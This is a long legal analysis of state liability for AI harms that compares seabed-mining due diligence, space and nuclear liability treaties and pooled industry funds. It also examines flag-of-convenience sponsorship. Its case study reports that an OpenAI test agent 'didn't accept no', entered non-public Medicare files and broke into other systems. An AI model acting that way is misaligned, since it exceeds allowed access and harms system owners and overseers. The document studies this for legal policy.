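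States have already disagreed about whether due diligence is a legal duty in the case of cyberattacks. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts involving information technology. The same year, the American lawyer Michael Schmitt, whose work Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites, argued that due diligence in cyberspace is law. France, Germany and the Netherlands have since treated it as binding. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that there is yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule for cyberspace. The United States went further in 2021, saying it had not found the state practice needed to show that due diligence is a general obligation.

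This dispute bears directly on AI, because a model that breaks into a foreign hospital's computers is carrying out a cyber operation from some state's territory. The position of the United States matters especially because several of the largest frontier developers are American. The United States could argue that it never accepted the general duty on which the claim depends.

Supporters of the duty can reply that a general rule does not need fresh practice for every invention. The ban on attacking neighbouring states, for example, covers drone attacks without a separate customary rule on drones. This reply is persuasive if the general rule exists, but the United States disputes that it does. The American position is awkward because the United States won the *Alabama* and *Trail Smelter* arbitrations by arguing that other governments should have controlled private companies. A court would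 probably apply the no-harm rule to an AI model that wrecked a power station, since the damage would resemble that in the older cases. It would be less likely to apply the rule to stolen data or lost sales.

### People beyond a state's borders

Human rights law raises a different difficulty, which is jurisdiction. The Covenant protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction, and a patient in Kenya is not obviously within the jurisdiction of the United States because a Californian company trained the model that harmed her. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court found that states can be responsible for significant cross-border harm to people caused by activities on their territory. They also cite the Human Rights Committee, which takes a similarly broad view of jurisdiction.

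The European Court of Human Rights has been much more restrictive. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young people in Portugal sued Portugal and more than 30 other countries over climate change. The Court held that the other countries' emissions did not place the applicants within those countries' jurisdiction. This is a serious problem for the argument about AI, since a company's servers give its government no more control over a foreign patient than a power station's emissions do. The United States has also long maintained that the Covenant does not apply outside US territory.

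The objection matters least for the risk that most concerns Druzin and colleagues. A catastrophe that could kill everyone threatens the licensing state's own residents, to whom the state clearly owes the duty. Regulating developers properly to protect them would protect foreigners too. But it is hard to prove that such a catastrophe is foreseeable. For a smaller accident abroad, foreseeability may be easier to prove, but the victims may not have rights against the licensing state. A claimant whose case falls between these two would therefore do better to ask their own government to bring a claim under the no-harm rule.

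### What custom leaves out

The seabed treaty gives a sponsoring state specific duties, such as requiring a contractor to guarantee that it can obey emergency orders. The duties that AI regulators could draw from custom are fewer and less certain. The ICJ described environmental impact assessment as part of a more general rule, but that rule still concerns risks to the environment (paragraph 297). It added that due diligence sometimes requires a state to notify and consult others about a risky activity (paragraph 299). A court could adapt these duties to a large training run, but none has yet done so, and custom does not specify which tests a regulator must require or how long a developer must wait for approval.

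The lack of a minimum standard for AI may matter more. On the seabed, a state's environmental rules must be at least as strict as the Authority's. The ICJ could likewise use the climate treaties to work out what diligence requires. It considered that full compliance with them suggests substantial compliance with customary law (paragraph 314). The nearest equivalent for AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024. Druzin and colleagues note that its drafters deliberately kept its principles general and that it does not specifically address existential risk. The convention would therefore give a judge little help in deciding whether a state had been diligent.

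Judges might be reluctant to invent the missing detail. The ICJ said in 2025 that it could not "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down" (paragraph 100). AI also has no body comparable to the Authority that could inspect a developer, ask a licensing state to explain its supervision or adopt stricter rules as models improved. States would have to monitor one another, despite the secrecy around frontier models.

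### Where a state could bring a claim

The Convention lets a state take a dispute about the Area to the Chamber without needing the other party's consent each time. No court has comparable jurisdiction over AI. Partly for this reason, Druzin and colleagues turned to human rights law, which already has bodies that hear complaints.

| Route | Who could use it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment of the ICJ | The injured state | Both states must have accepted the Court's jurisdiction |
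| Arbitration | The injured state | The licensing state must agree |
| Human Rights Committee | States and, in some cases, victims | Both procedures are optional, and the Committee's findings are not binding judgments |
| European Court of Human Rights | States and victims | It hears cases only against its member states and rarely accepts claims over harm abroad |
| Advisory opinion of the ICJ | The UN General Assembly | It awards no compensation |

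More than 70 states have accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, many of them with exceptions. Britain and Japan are among them, so another state that has done the same might be able to sue either country over a model it had licensed. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it, and China has none in force. Some treaties on other subjects, such as aviation safety, allow states to take disputes to the Court, but only over a breach of the treaty itself.

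The human rights bodies have similar gaps. Neither the United States nor China lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has not ratified the Covenant. The United States allows complaints from other states that have accepted the same procedure, but that procedure leads at most to conciliation. The European Court can issue binding judgments against Britain, France or Germany, though after *Duarte Agostinho* a victim outside Europe would have little chance of success.

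An injured state with no court to go to could still take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards the licensing state until that state complies. Countermeasures have to be proportionate, and they would be unlawful if a court later found that the licensing state had owed no duty over AI. A small country would also have little to withhold from a large one.

An advisory opinion is probably the most realistic way to get an answer. The General Assembly, which requested the climate opinion in 2023, could ask the ICJ what obligations a state has when private companies on its territory develop AI that could seriously harm people elsewhere. No single country can veto such a request. The opinion would not compensate anyone for losses, and the Court might decline to go into detail. But it could settle whether due diligence applies outside environmental matters and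 whether a state must assess a model's risks before licensing it. Any government could then cite the opinion in negotiations.

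## The case for strict or pooled liability, tested on the AI incidents of 2026

Even if the ICJ confirmed that states must supervise AI developers with due diligence, an injured state would still have to prove that the licensing state had been careless and that its carelessness caused the damage. Supporters of strict liability consider this burden too heavy for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, by Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics, explains that fault and causation are hard to prove in ordinary lawsuits against companies because nobody can fully explain why a model acted as it did, its behaviour may change after release, and several firms may have shaped the product that did the harm. A claim against a government would involve the same problems and also require proof of poor supervision.

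A treaty could avoid these questions by making the developer or its government pay for any damage a model causes, even if no one was at fault. It could also make AI companies pay into a common fund or cover one another's debts. The Chamber rejected strict liability for sponsoring states, but it was interpreting a treaty that already had a fault rule, and governments drafting a new one could choose differently. Several incidents in 2026 provide real cases for testing that choice. They involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little human direction.

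### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare website

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that researchers use to look up aggregated statistics. The site is run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, gives the time as early on 19 June in eastern Australia. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*), as the Medicare site had also refused some of its requests.

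OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September they emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there read the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September.

OpenAI said its models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It said it spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". On 29 September it apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in September that the agent's contact with three other public websites appeared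 normal, but the Guardian reported in November that it had accessed three other systems, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

The Medicare breach was one of many incidents. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of its agents misbehaving. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) mentions a string of hacking incidents at companies including Anthropic. FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that agents also got into sites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that Albanese spoke of dozens of cases. The Medicare breach is the most useful of these for testing a rule between states, because an American company's agent entered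 a foreign government's system.

### The Chamber's questions

If the United States had owed Australia the duties of a sponsoring state, and some court could hear the claim, a court following the Chamber's reasoning would work through five questions. The first would be which rule OpenAI had broken.

No international standard for AI agents exists, so Australia would have to rely on national law. Marles told reporters in September that the incident raised questions about whether the law had been broken. By November, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a report from the aggregator HeadTopics, described the agent as having broken no current law. That description calls for caution because, according to the same report, the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation only because nobody had formally reported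 a crime. The likely obstacle is intent, because Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who means to get the data and knows that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff may have known nothing until August. Without a wrongful act by the company, the claim against the United States might fail at this first question, unless the United States had broken a direct obligation of its own.

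The court would then ask what the United States had required of OpenAI. In June 2026 a developer needed no federal licence to train or test a model. Federal law did prohibit hacking, but that offence also requires intent. Under California's frontier AI Act, a large developer's safety framework had to cover internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. The Act's duty to report incidents was much narrower, covering only those that involved death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare breach to Californian officials, let alone to Australia. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report, notes that companies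 still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

Whether these measures were reasonably appropriate depends on what was known in June. The United States could point out that the Hugging Face attack came later and that, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the Medicare breach may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Australia could reply that California's legislators had already written the danger of models evading oversight into law, and that due diligence covers plausible risks as well as proven ones. Australia would have the better argument, because no federal statute appears to have made any official responsible for supervising a developer's internal tests. The American defence would be even weaker for incidents after July.

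It would be much harder to show that better supervision would have prevented the breach. OpenAI was running the agent internally, so a licence that covered only the release of models would not have applied. A ban on letting agents with reduced safeguards use the open internet would have prevented it, but a careful government might not have adopted one in early 2026, since the purpose of the test was to have the agent look things up online. A milder rule might have required developers to monitor their agents live. OpenAI found the incident only by reviewing old records, so live monitoring could have let staff stop the agent, but they might not have read the alert. A court would need the agent's logs, a description of the missing safeguards and a record of what American officials knew about OpenAI's tests. None of this is public, and neither are the findings of the Australian government's review.

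Australia could more easily prove that the lack of an American reporting rule delayed news of the breach. OpenAI notified Services Australia 29 days after documenting the breach, and a three-day deadline would have moved the warning to mid-August. But nobody has identified any harm from the delay.

The damage is the weakest part of the claim. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Marles calling the impact "relatively minor", because the agent had seen aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. In its notice to Services Australia, OpenAI likewise reported no evidence that the agent had viewed personal information, deleted data or kept its access. Australia set up a taskforce, ran a forensic investigation and decided to move the site's data to a better-protected platform, but it has published no figure for the costs. The United States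 could also argue that Australia contributed to the loss. The site was a dated system, and the government noticed nothing until OpenAI emailed it.

Australia would probably recover nothing under the seabed rule. Under strict liability, it would not matter what the United States had required or whether better supervision would have helped. Australia would still have to prove damage, however, so it could expect at most the cost of its investigation. The difference between the two rules would be far greater if the same agent had halted Medicare payments or shut down hospital computers, because the damage might run to billions of dollars while the evidence about American supervision would be just as thin.

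### Australia's choice of remedy

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the government's rapid review. His government plans a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, and legislation in 2027. AI companies would have to open their models for evaluation and report immediately when a model goes rogue, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The recommendations only ask officials to consider such reporting, and they set no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law.

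The review also asked officials to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, which would apply when the responsible company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposal would deal with the problem of intent, but it would still impose only a duty of effort, much like due diligence. So a government that had just been the victim of an AI incident proposed a fault standard. This is only weak evidence against strict liability, because criminal law usually requires fault and the offence would not compensate victims.

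The plans for reporting and independent evaluation are more relevant to the argument, because a government can use them to make companies produce the evidence that claims about supervision usually lack. If OpenAI had been required to submit its agents for testing before June, the results might have shown whether the breach was foreseeable. But Australia can require this only of companies that do business there, and it cannot make American officials explain how they supervised OpenAI. A treaty based on fault would itself have to require licensing states to share such evidence with a state whose systems were harmed.

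### A Soviet satellite in Canada

States are already strictly liable for damage from falling spacecraft. Under Article II of the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. A government can therefore owe compensation for damage caused by a private company's rocket even if it supervised the company perfectly.

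Liability still depends on fault in orbit, where one satellite operator may damage another's equipment. Treating orbit differently from the ground is easy to justify, because satellite operators chose to take part in a risky activity and people on the ground did not. Services Australia was in a similar position to the people on the ground, since it had no dealings with the agent and gained nothing from the test.

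The best-known claim under the convention concerns Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor. On 24 January 1978 it fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada spent nearly C$14 million searching for and cleaning up the debris, and in January 1979 it claimed C$6,041,174.70 of this from the Soviet Union. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

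Strict liability simplifies what a claimant has to prove, but it does not force a powerful state to pay. Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had designed the reactor badly, or that a careful ministry would have stopped the launch. This was a great advantage because the records were in Moscow. But Canada recovered only about half of its claim, more than three years after the crash. The convention provides for a claims commission when states cannot agree, but the commission's decision is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound by it.

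The dispute was also about what counts as damage. The convention covers death, injury, impairment of health, and loss of or damage to property. The debris had hurt nobody, so Canada argued that it had damaged property by making part of the country's territory unfit for use. If an AI treaty copied this definition, Australia would have more difficulty showing damage than Canada did, because an agent that reads a file does not change it. An AI treaty would have to state whether compensation covers stolen data and the cost of checking that a system is safe again.

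Canada could fairly easily prove which state was responsible because pieces of the satellite were lying on its territory. An AI agent may leave much less evidence. Australia learned about the Medicare breach from the company that caused it, and strict liability might have given that company, or its government, more reason to keep quiet. The review's idea of legally protecting those who disclose incidents would reduce this risk, but a treaty could not also protect them from paying compensation without defeating the purpose of strict liability.

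Strict liability can also improve licensing, because a government that may have to pay has a reason to demand insurance. In the United States, a company seeking a rocket launch licence must insure against third-party claims up to the largest probable loss, as estimated by officials, or $500 million, whichever is lower. Above that amount, the federal government may cover successful claims up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, if Congress provides the money. A government strictly liable for AI could require similar insurance from developers, though officials would find it much harder to estimate the largest probable loss from a model than from a rocket.

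### Strict liability up to a cap

Two nuclear energy treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, place strict liability on the company that operates a nuclear plant instead of on the state. The operator must pay for an accident even if nobody proves it was at fault. Under a rule lawyers call channelling, victims can claim only against the operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Operators must carry insurance, and the treaties let states cap the total an operator owes.

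Governments then add their own money. Under the Paris system and its supplementary Brussels treaty, the operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the state where the plant stands at least another €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million more, for a total of at least €1.5 billion. The state pays its share because it agreed to help fund compensation, so victims do not have to prove that its inspectors were negligent.

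*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* identifies several features of such systems that could transfer to AI, including strict liability, channelling, compensation funds and international pooling of risk. The paper treats each as a trade-off and does not recommend a particular scheme. Strict liability would spare victims from having to explain an opaque model's behaviour and give developers a strong reason to prevent accidents. But it might punish companies for accidents they could not have foreseen, and discourage useful work.

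Channelling requires deciding which company should pay. A nuclear operator is usually large and runs a single, identifiable plant. With AI, a start-up in Southeast Asia may build a medical chatbot on an American model, and a claim over a defect it had no means of finding could ruin it. According to the paper, the problem of choosing the right company is almost insoluble in such a fragmented industry. Germany and Austria had made a related complaint, that nuclear channelling lets other negligent parties escape liability.

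The Medicare incident suggests that the problem is smaller for some kinds of accident. OpenAI built the model, set the task and ran the test, so there is no doubt which company would be liable. A treaty could begin with strict liability for agents that developers run themselves, and leave the chatbot built by a start-up to national courts. It would still need a deadline for claims and a definition of an "AI incident", which *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts will be contentious. The nuclear treaties generally allow ten years for claims over property damage. For states that accepted the 2004 amendments, the limit for personal injury is generally thirty years, because radiation can take decades to make people ill. Claims over most break-ins would need much less time, but claims over a hidden defect in a medical model could need as long.

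### Making the industry cover its members

Even an insured developer may be unable to pay for a very large accident. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, proposes that the other frontier AI companies then pay the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on American guaranty associations, through which surviving insurance companies help pay the customers of one that has failed. Each company's share would depend on its risk, which regulators could estimate from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue.

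Suppose an agent causes $5 billion of damage and its developer can pay only $2 billion. Three other companies belong to the scheme, and a formula assigns them 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the shared risk. They would cover the remaining $3 billion by paying $1.5 billion, $900 million and $600 million, so the victims would receive the full amount. Each company would therefore have a reason to watch the others and to share any technique that made an accident less likely. Friedman compares this with large American law firms, which compete but have formed mutual insurers.

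Owners of American nuclear plants already share liability in a similar way. Since 1975 the owners of all reactors have had to contribute if an accident at one of them costs more than its insurance covers, and the system can now raise roughly $16 billion. The owners formed an organisation to inspect one another's plants only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so shared liability alone had not been enough to make them do it.

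Rival AI companies might find this kind of monitoring harder because they would have to reveal trade secrets to one another, and competition authorities might object to such close cooperation. Regulators could also choose a poor measure of risk. If they based charges on computing power, a careful company would pay more than a careless one with fewer chips, which would weaken the reward for safety.

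A larger limitation for victims is that the proposal does not change the rules for deciding whether the first company is liable. Friedman presents this as an advantage, because the scheme could work alongside any liability law. But if victims had to prove fault and failed, the other companies would owe nothing. Shared liability solves the problem of a developer that cannot pay, but victims who cannot prove negligence would also need strict liability. A pool created by one country's law would also leave out developers abroad, unless a treaty required every licensing state to enrol its developers.

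A fund can compensate victims without holding any company liable. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries paid people who suffered serious side effects, regardless of who was at fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* notes that people could claim even in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts. A similar AI fund, paid for by a levy on developers, could help people who would never manage to sue a company in California. The paper's main reservation is that if taxpayers backed the fund, the public could bear the losses from a technology that mostly earns profits for private companies, whereas vaccination protects everyone.

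The hypothetical $5 billion accident shows how much the choice of rule matters. In this example, the developer can pay $2 billion, everyone else can pay what they owe, and the capped scheme offers $1.5 billion in total. The $1.5 billion comes from treating the Paris figures as if they were in dollars.

| Rule | What the victims must prove | Who pays | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed rule, all elements proved | The developer's wrongful act, the state's negligence and that this negligence caused all the damage | Developer $2 billion, state $3 billion | $0 |
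| Seabed rule, state's negligence not proved | The developer's wrongful act | Developer $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Strict liability of the state, as for spacecraft | That the model caused the damage | State $5 billion, some of which it may recover from the developer | $0 |
| Capped liability of the operator, as for nuclear plants | That the model caused the damage | Developer $700 million, states $800 million | $3.5 billion |
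| Shared residual liability | Whatever the ordinary law requires against the developer | Developer $2 billion, other developers $3 billion | $0 |

On these figures, the capped scheme leaves more unpaid than a seabed claim in which the victims cannot prove anything against the state. It would still be better for victims who could not prove a wrongful act by the developer, since they would otherwise receive nothing.

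### Objections to dropping fault

Governments have rarely agreed to pay for accidents that were not their fault. The main example is the space convention, which now has about 100 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. But it was negotiated when governments carried out almost all launches themselves and launches were fairly rare. Private companies build most frontier AI, and people use it constantly. A state that accepted the same rule for AI would have to cover an unknown number of accidents by companies it did not control. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also predicts that rivalry between the United States and China will make any agreement on liability hard to reach. A treaty confined to physical damage, or to agents that developers run themselves, would have a better chance.

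Capped liability is easier to accept because companies can insure against a known sum, but the cap may bear little relation to the damage. Japan put no limit on what the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant could owe, though it required only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security for each site. Since the 2011 accident, the operator has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over 80 times the required security, which it could pay only with financial help from the state. Under a treaty cap, the victims might have had to bear most of that loss.

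No arrangement among companies or governments could pay for the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that an AI system might help someone release a worse virus. A pool would be especially fragile because an accident that large would probably destroy the market value of every company expected to contribute. For such risks, liability can help only by changing what companies and governments do beforehand. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that financial penalties can do this. He told the Guardian that AI companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants the people who run them to face criminal liability.

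Strict liability would give states a reason to supervise well, since they would not have to pay for accidents they prevented. It would also encourage them to go beyond due diligence, and they would gain nothing by avoiding inspections. Defenders of the seabed's fault rule also argue that it rewards good supervision, because a diligent state owes nothing, but this gives little reason to prefer it to strict liability. The fault rule's advantage is that more governments might accept it, because they could control their liability by supervising properly.

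Governments could keep the fault standard but shift the burden of proof. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, allows a court to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. An AI treaty could go further and presume that a licensing state's poor supervision caused the damage unless the state showed otherwise. The Chamber did not allow such a presumption for the seabed. In the Medicare case, this presumption would have required the United States to produce any records of how it supervised OpenAI's tests, and to bear the consequences if it had none.

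## Whether companies can choose a lenient state

A treaty will achieve little, however it divides the burden of proof, if a developer can get its licence from a government that scrutinises it lightly. The Chamber saw this danger in seabed mining and held all sponsoring states, rich and poor, to the same duties. Foreign companies have continued to find small states to sponsor them since then, but it is hard to tell whether they wanted weak supervision or access to the minerals.

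### Equal duties for rich and poor states

In paragraph 159, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a business based in a rich country could set up a subsidiary in a developing one and obtain sponsorship there "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations and controls". The judges called such sponsors states "of convenience". The term recalls flags of convenience in shipping, where owners register vessels in countries such as Panama or Liberia to save tax or avoid stricter safety rules. The judges warned that if the practice spread to mining, states would no longer apply the highest environmental standards uniformly.

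The judges based equal treatment mainly on the text of the Convention. The Convention supports developing countries' participation in the Area, but articles 140 and 148 limit that support to what Part XI specifically provides. Part XI gives these countries reserved sites, training and help with technology. It doesn't lower their duties as sponsors, so the Chamber concluded that those duties apply equally to all sponsoring states (paragraph 158). The judges warned about states of convenience afterwards, as a reason why this result made sense.

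Precaution is the exception to equal treatment. It may require more of a developed state because Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration applies to states "according to their capabilities" (paragraph 161). The exception does not cover best environmental practices. Under paragraph 160, the Authority can also make rules that set different direct obligations for rich and poor sponsors.

The exception may extend to a state's general duty to supervise. Precaution is also part of due diligence, so a poor state could argue that this duty is lighter wherever the science is uncertain, which in the deep sea is almost everywhere. The opinion does not address this argument. A court might answer that a state that cannot judge a risk should hire someone who can, or decline to sponsor.

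Donald Anton, a lawyer who acted for the IUCN in the case, told Mongabay in 2021 that the ruling left countries with small budgets two choices: to take on the whole duty or to stay out of the business. Because every sponsor has the same duties, a company gains no legal advantage by choosing a poor one. But equal duties do not provide a poor state with inspectors, and a company looking for light supervision would care more about who inspects its ships than about what the treaty requires.

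### Who owns and runs the Nauru and Tonga contractors

The Speaker of Nauru's parliament certified a constitutional amendment on 13 May 2026 that renamed the country the Republic of Naoero, according to PINA's *Nauru officially renamed Republic of Naoero* (2026). The Tribune's *Nauru, the world's 3rd-smallest country, changes its name to Naoero* reports that the United Nations website lists the country under that name. The 2011 opinion and the company that the country sponsors, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc., use the older name.

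That company told the Authority in 2011 that it no longer had links to Nautilus, its original Canadian parent, or to anyone else outside Nauru. By then, two Nauruan foundations owned it. But a former head of Nautilus, who had also founded the Canadian mining company DeepGreen, sat on its board and signed its contract with the Authority. *Environmental Obligations and Liability of Private Contractors*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Hamburg (Leite Neves da Luz, 2024), gives this account. DeepGreen later became The Metals Company, which owns both the Nauru and the Tonga contractors and has since also sought permits from the United States.

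The Tongan case was more open, since Nautilus owned all the shares in Tonga Offshore Mining when the company applied. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission accepted Tonga's sponsorship because the certificate was in proper form. DeepGreen bought Tonga Offshore Mining in early 2020, after Nautilus went bankrupt. The exploration contract requires the company to find a new sponsor if control of the company changes, but the Authority saw no need for one because the Tongan government did not object to the new management.

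Mongabay found that the company's managers in 2021 were Australian and Canadian employees of DeepGreen, and that the only Tongan in the company no longer appeared in a management role. The Civil Society Forum of Tonga and other groups wrote to the Authority to say that Canada should be the sponsor. Pelenatita Kara, who works for the forum, doubted that any Tongan was checking the company's work.

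The published terms give the sponsors little in return. Mongabay reported in 2021 that Tonga would receive $1.25 per ton of nodules mined, which might be 0.16 per cent of the activity's value. At that rate, Tonga would need royalties on 640 million tons to pay the hypothetical $800 million debt described earlier. Nauru had agreed to exempt its contractor from income tax, and its royalty was still undecided. Both governments may have negotiated better terms since. A tax exemption is a normal way to attract a foreign investor and does not by itself show that a government also promised light supervision.

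A similar partnership had already failed in Papua New Guinea. Nautilus planned a mine in the country's own waters, and the project's collapse left the country $157 million in debt. Kara feared that the same would happen to Tonga.

### How the Authority reads "effective control"

The Convention requires a company under foreign control to have a second sponsor, which was supposed to make this arrangement harder. In paragraph 77, the Chamber described nationality and control as separate links but did not define control.

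Control could mean economic control, which lies with whoever owns and manages the company. On this reading, the Nauru and Tonga contractors would also need certificates from Canada. Control could also mean regulatory control, the legal power a government has over a company registered in its territory. In 2011, some members of the Authority argued that control included ownership, while others thought a certificate was enough to prove control. They could not agree, and the Commission left each state to define control in its own law.

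In practice, the sponsoring state decides whether it controls the company it wants to sponsor. Leite Neves da Luz found that the Authority checks only the company's registration and the certificate of sponsorship. If the parent and subsidiary are formally separate, the Authority does not ask for a certificate from the parent's home state, and no contractor had ever presented one.

A sensible argument for regulatory control is that the state of registration can fine the company, cancel its licence or send inspectors, whereas a parent's home state may have no power over a subsidiary abroad. Registration is also easy to verify, while ownership can change and holding companies may conceal it. International law generally treats a company as a national of the state that incorporated it, as the International Court of Justice held in the *Barcelona Traction* case in 1970.

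But under this reading, the requirement of a second sponsor would almost never apply, so an economic test of control fits the text better. If registration proves both nationality and control, a company could hardly ever have the nationality of one state and be under the control of another. A foreign company could also buy a contractor outright without changing who "controlled" it, as the Tongan takeover shows.

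Under the stricter reading, the two contractors would need Canada's signature and would also become ineligible for the reserved sites they were exploring, because an applicant for such a site must be under the effective control of a developing state. Members who wanted to preserve these partnerships therefore had a strong reason to prefer the looser reading.

Similar doubts apply to other contractors. Blue Minerals Jamaica belongs to Allseas, an offshore engineering group based in Switzerland. In December 2020, Blue Minerals Jamaica's three new directors were also directors of the group's Swiss mining company. The Authority did not ask Switzerland for a certificate of sponsorship. Ocean Mineral Singapore explores a reserved site, although Singapore was among the richest countries in the world per person when the contract began. No rule prevents this, because the Authority has not defined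 "developing state".

### What the sponsors' laws require

Since the 2011 opinion, the sponsoring states Belgium, Tonga, Singapore, Nauru, China, France, Kiribati and the Cook Islands have passed laws covering the Area, and the United Kingdom has amended an older law. Fiji, Tuvalu and Micronesia have also passed laws, though none of them sponsors a current contractor. But Leite Neves da Luz counted only 11 of 21 sponsoring states with laws specifically about deep-seabed mining. His dates for states with private or partly private projects show how often the contract came before the law.

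| Sponsoring state | First contract began | Law covering the Area | Time without such a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru | July 2011 | October 2015 | 4 years 3 months |
| Tonga | January 2012 | August 2014 | 2 years 7 months |
| Belgium | January 2013 | 2013 | Less than a year |
| United Kingdom | February 2013 | 1981, amended 2014 | None |
| Kiribati | January 2015 | May 2017 | 2 years 4 months |
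| Singapore | January 2015 | 2015 | Less than a year |
| Cook Islands | July 2016 | June 2019 | 2 years 11 months |
| Jamaica | April 2021 | None by 2024 | More than 2 years |

Nauru went more than four years without the law that the Chamber required, although its own proposal had led to the ruling. By the Chamber's reasoning, every sponsoring state without such a law would have been in breach for as long as it lacked one.

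As written, the small states' laws are not especially lenient. Tonga, Nauru and Kiribati require contractors to provide a security deposit and insurance. Tonga's statute created a seabed authority to review environmental assessments and seek outside expert advice, and Nauru's lets people bring claims against contractors in its Supreme Court. By contrast, Leite Neves da Luz found that Singapore's law gives officials no powers to monitor contractors, so a company comparing only the statutes might well prefer Singapore.

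The Pacific laws resemble one another because the states drew on a common regional framework. The European Union also spent €4.4 million on a project to help Pacific governments write their mining codes. The Pacific Network on Globalisation, a campaign group, objected in 2018 that the resulting codes did not adequately protect the environment or indigenous peoples' rights. But the states had little room to compete by offering the weakest law, because they were working from a shared text.

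Any leniency is more likely to be in enforcement, and governments publish little about that. There is no well-known case of a sponsoring state fining its contractor or withdrawing sponsorship because of a breach. This could mean that contractors have behaved well, that governments deal with problems privately, or that nobody is checking. Officials also have less to enforce during exploration than they would during commercial mining.

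Nauru sided with its contractor over the company's complaint about the Authority's compliance inquiry, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026). This is the clearest recent evidence of Nauru's attitude. Two days after the Chamber's interim order, the Council extended the contract by five years. Nauru's government called the order a unanimous decision in the company's favour and said its priority was to protect its role as a sponsoring state.

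A sponsor can legitimately defend its company's right to a fair procedure. But it also has a duty to help the Authority secure compliance, and supporting the company against a compliance inquiry is in tension with that duty. Nauru could remove much of the doubt by publishing its own inspectors' findings.

### Whether these are states of convenience

Leite Neves da Luz studied whether the rules allow a system of convenience to develop. He compared how states had written the international duties into national law, and examined how the Authority and the Tribunal interpreted those duties. He focused on states with private contractors and documents in English, and used unofficial translations for some others. He left Jamaica out of the detailed comparison because it had no law to compare.

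In his chapter on sponsorship, he concludes that the Authority's reading of control creates a tendency towards such a system. In the chapter on national laws, he adds that differences in insurance, liability and penalties give a parent company a reason to compare sponsors. He is less certain that companies will act on it, and in his discussion of liability he calls the outcome unclear.

This caution is justified. Comparing legal texts can show that companies are able to choose a lenient state, but it cannot establish why a company chose a particular one. The legal scholar Edwin Egede has pointed out that the Chamber's warning concerned companies that hope for lighter rules, and foreign ownership alone does not prove that hope.

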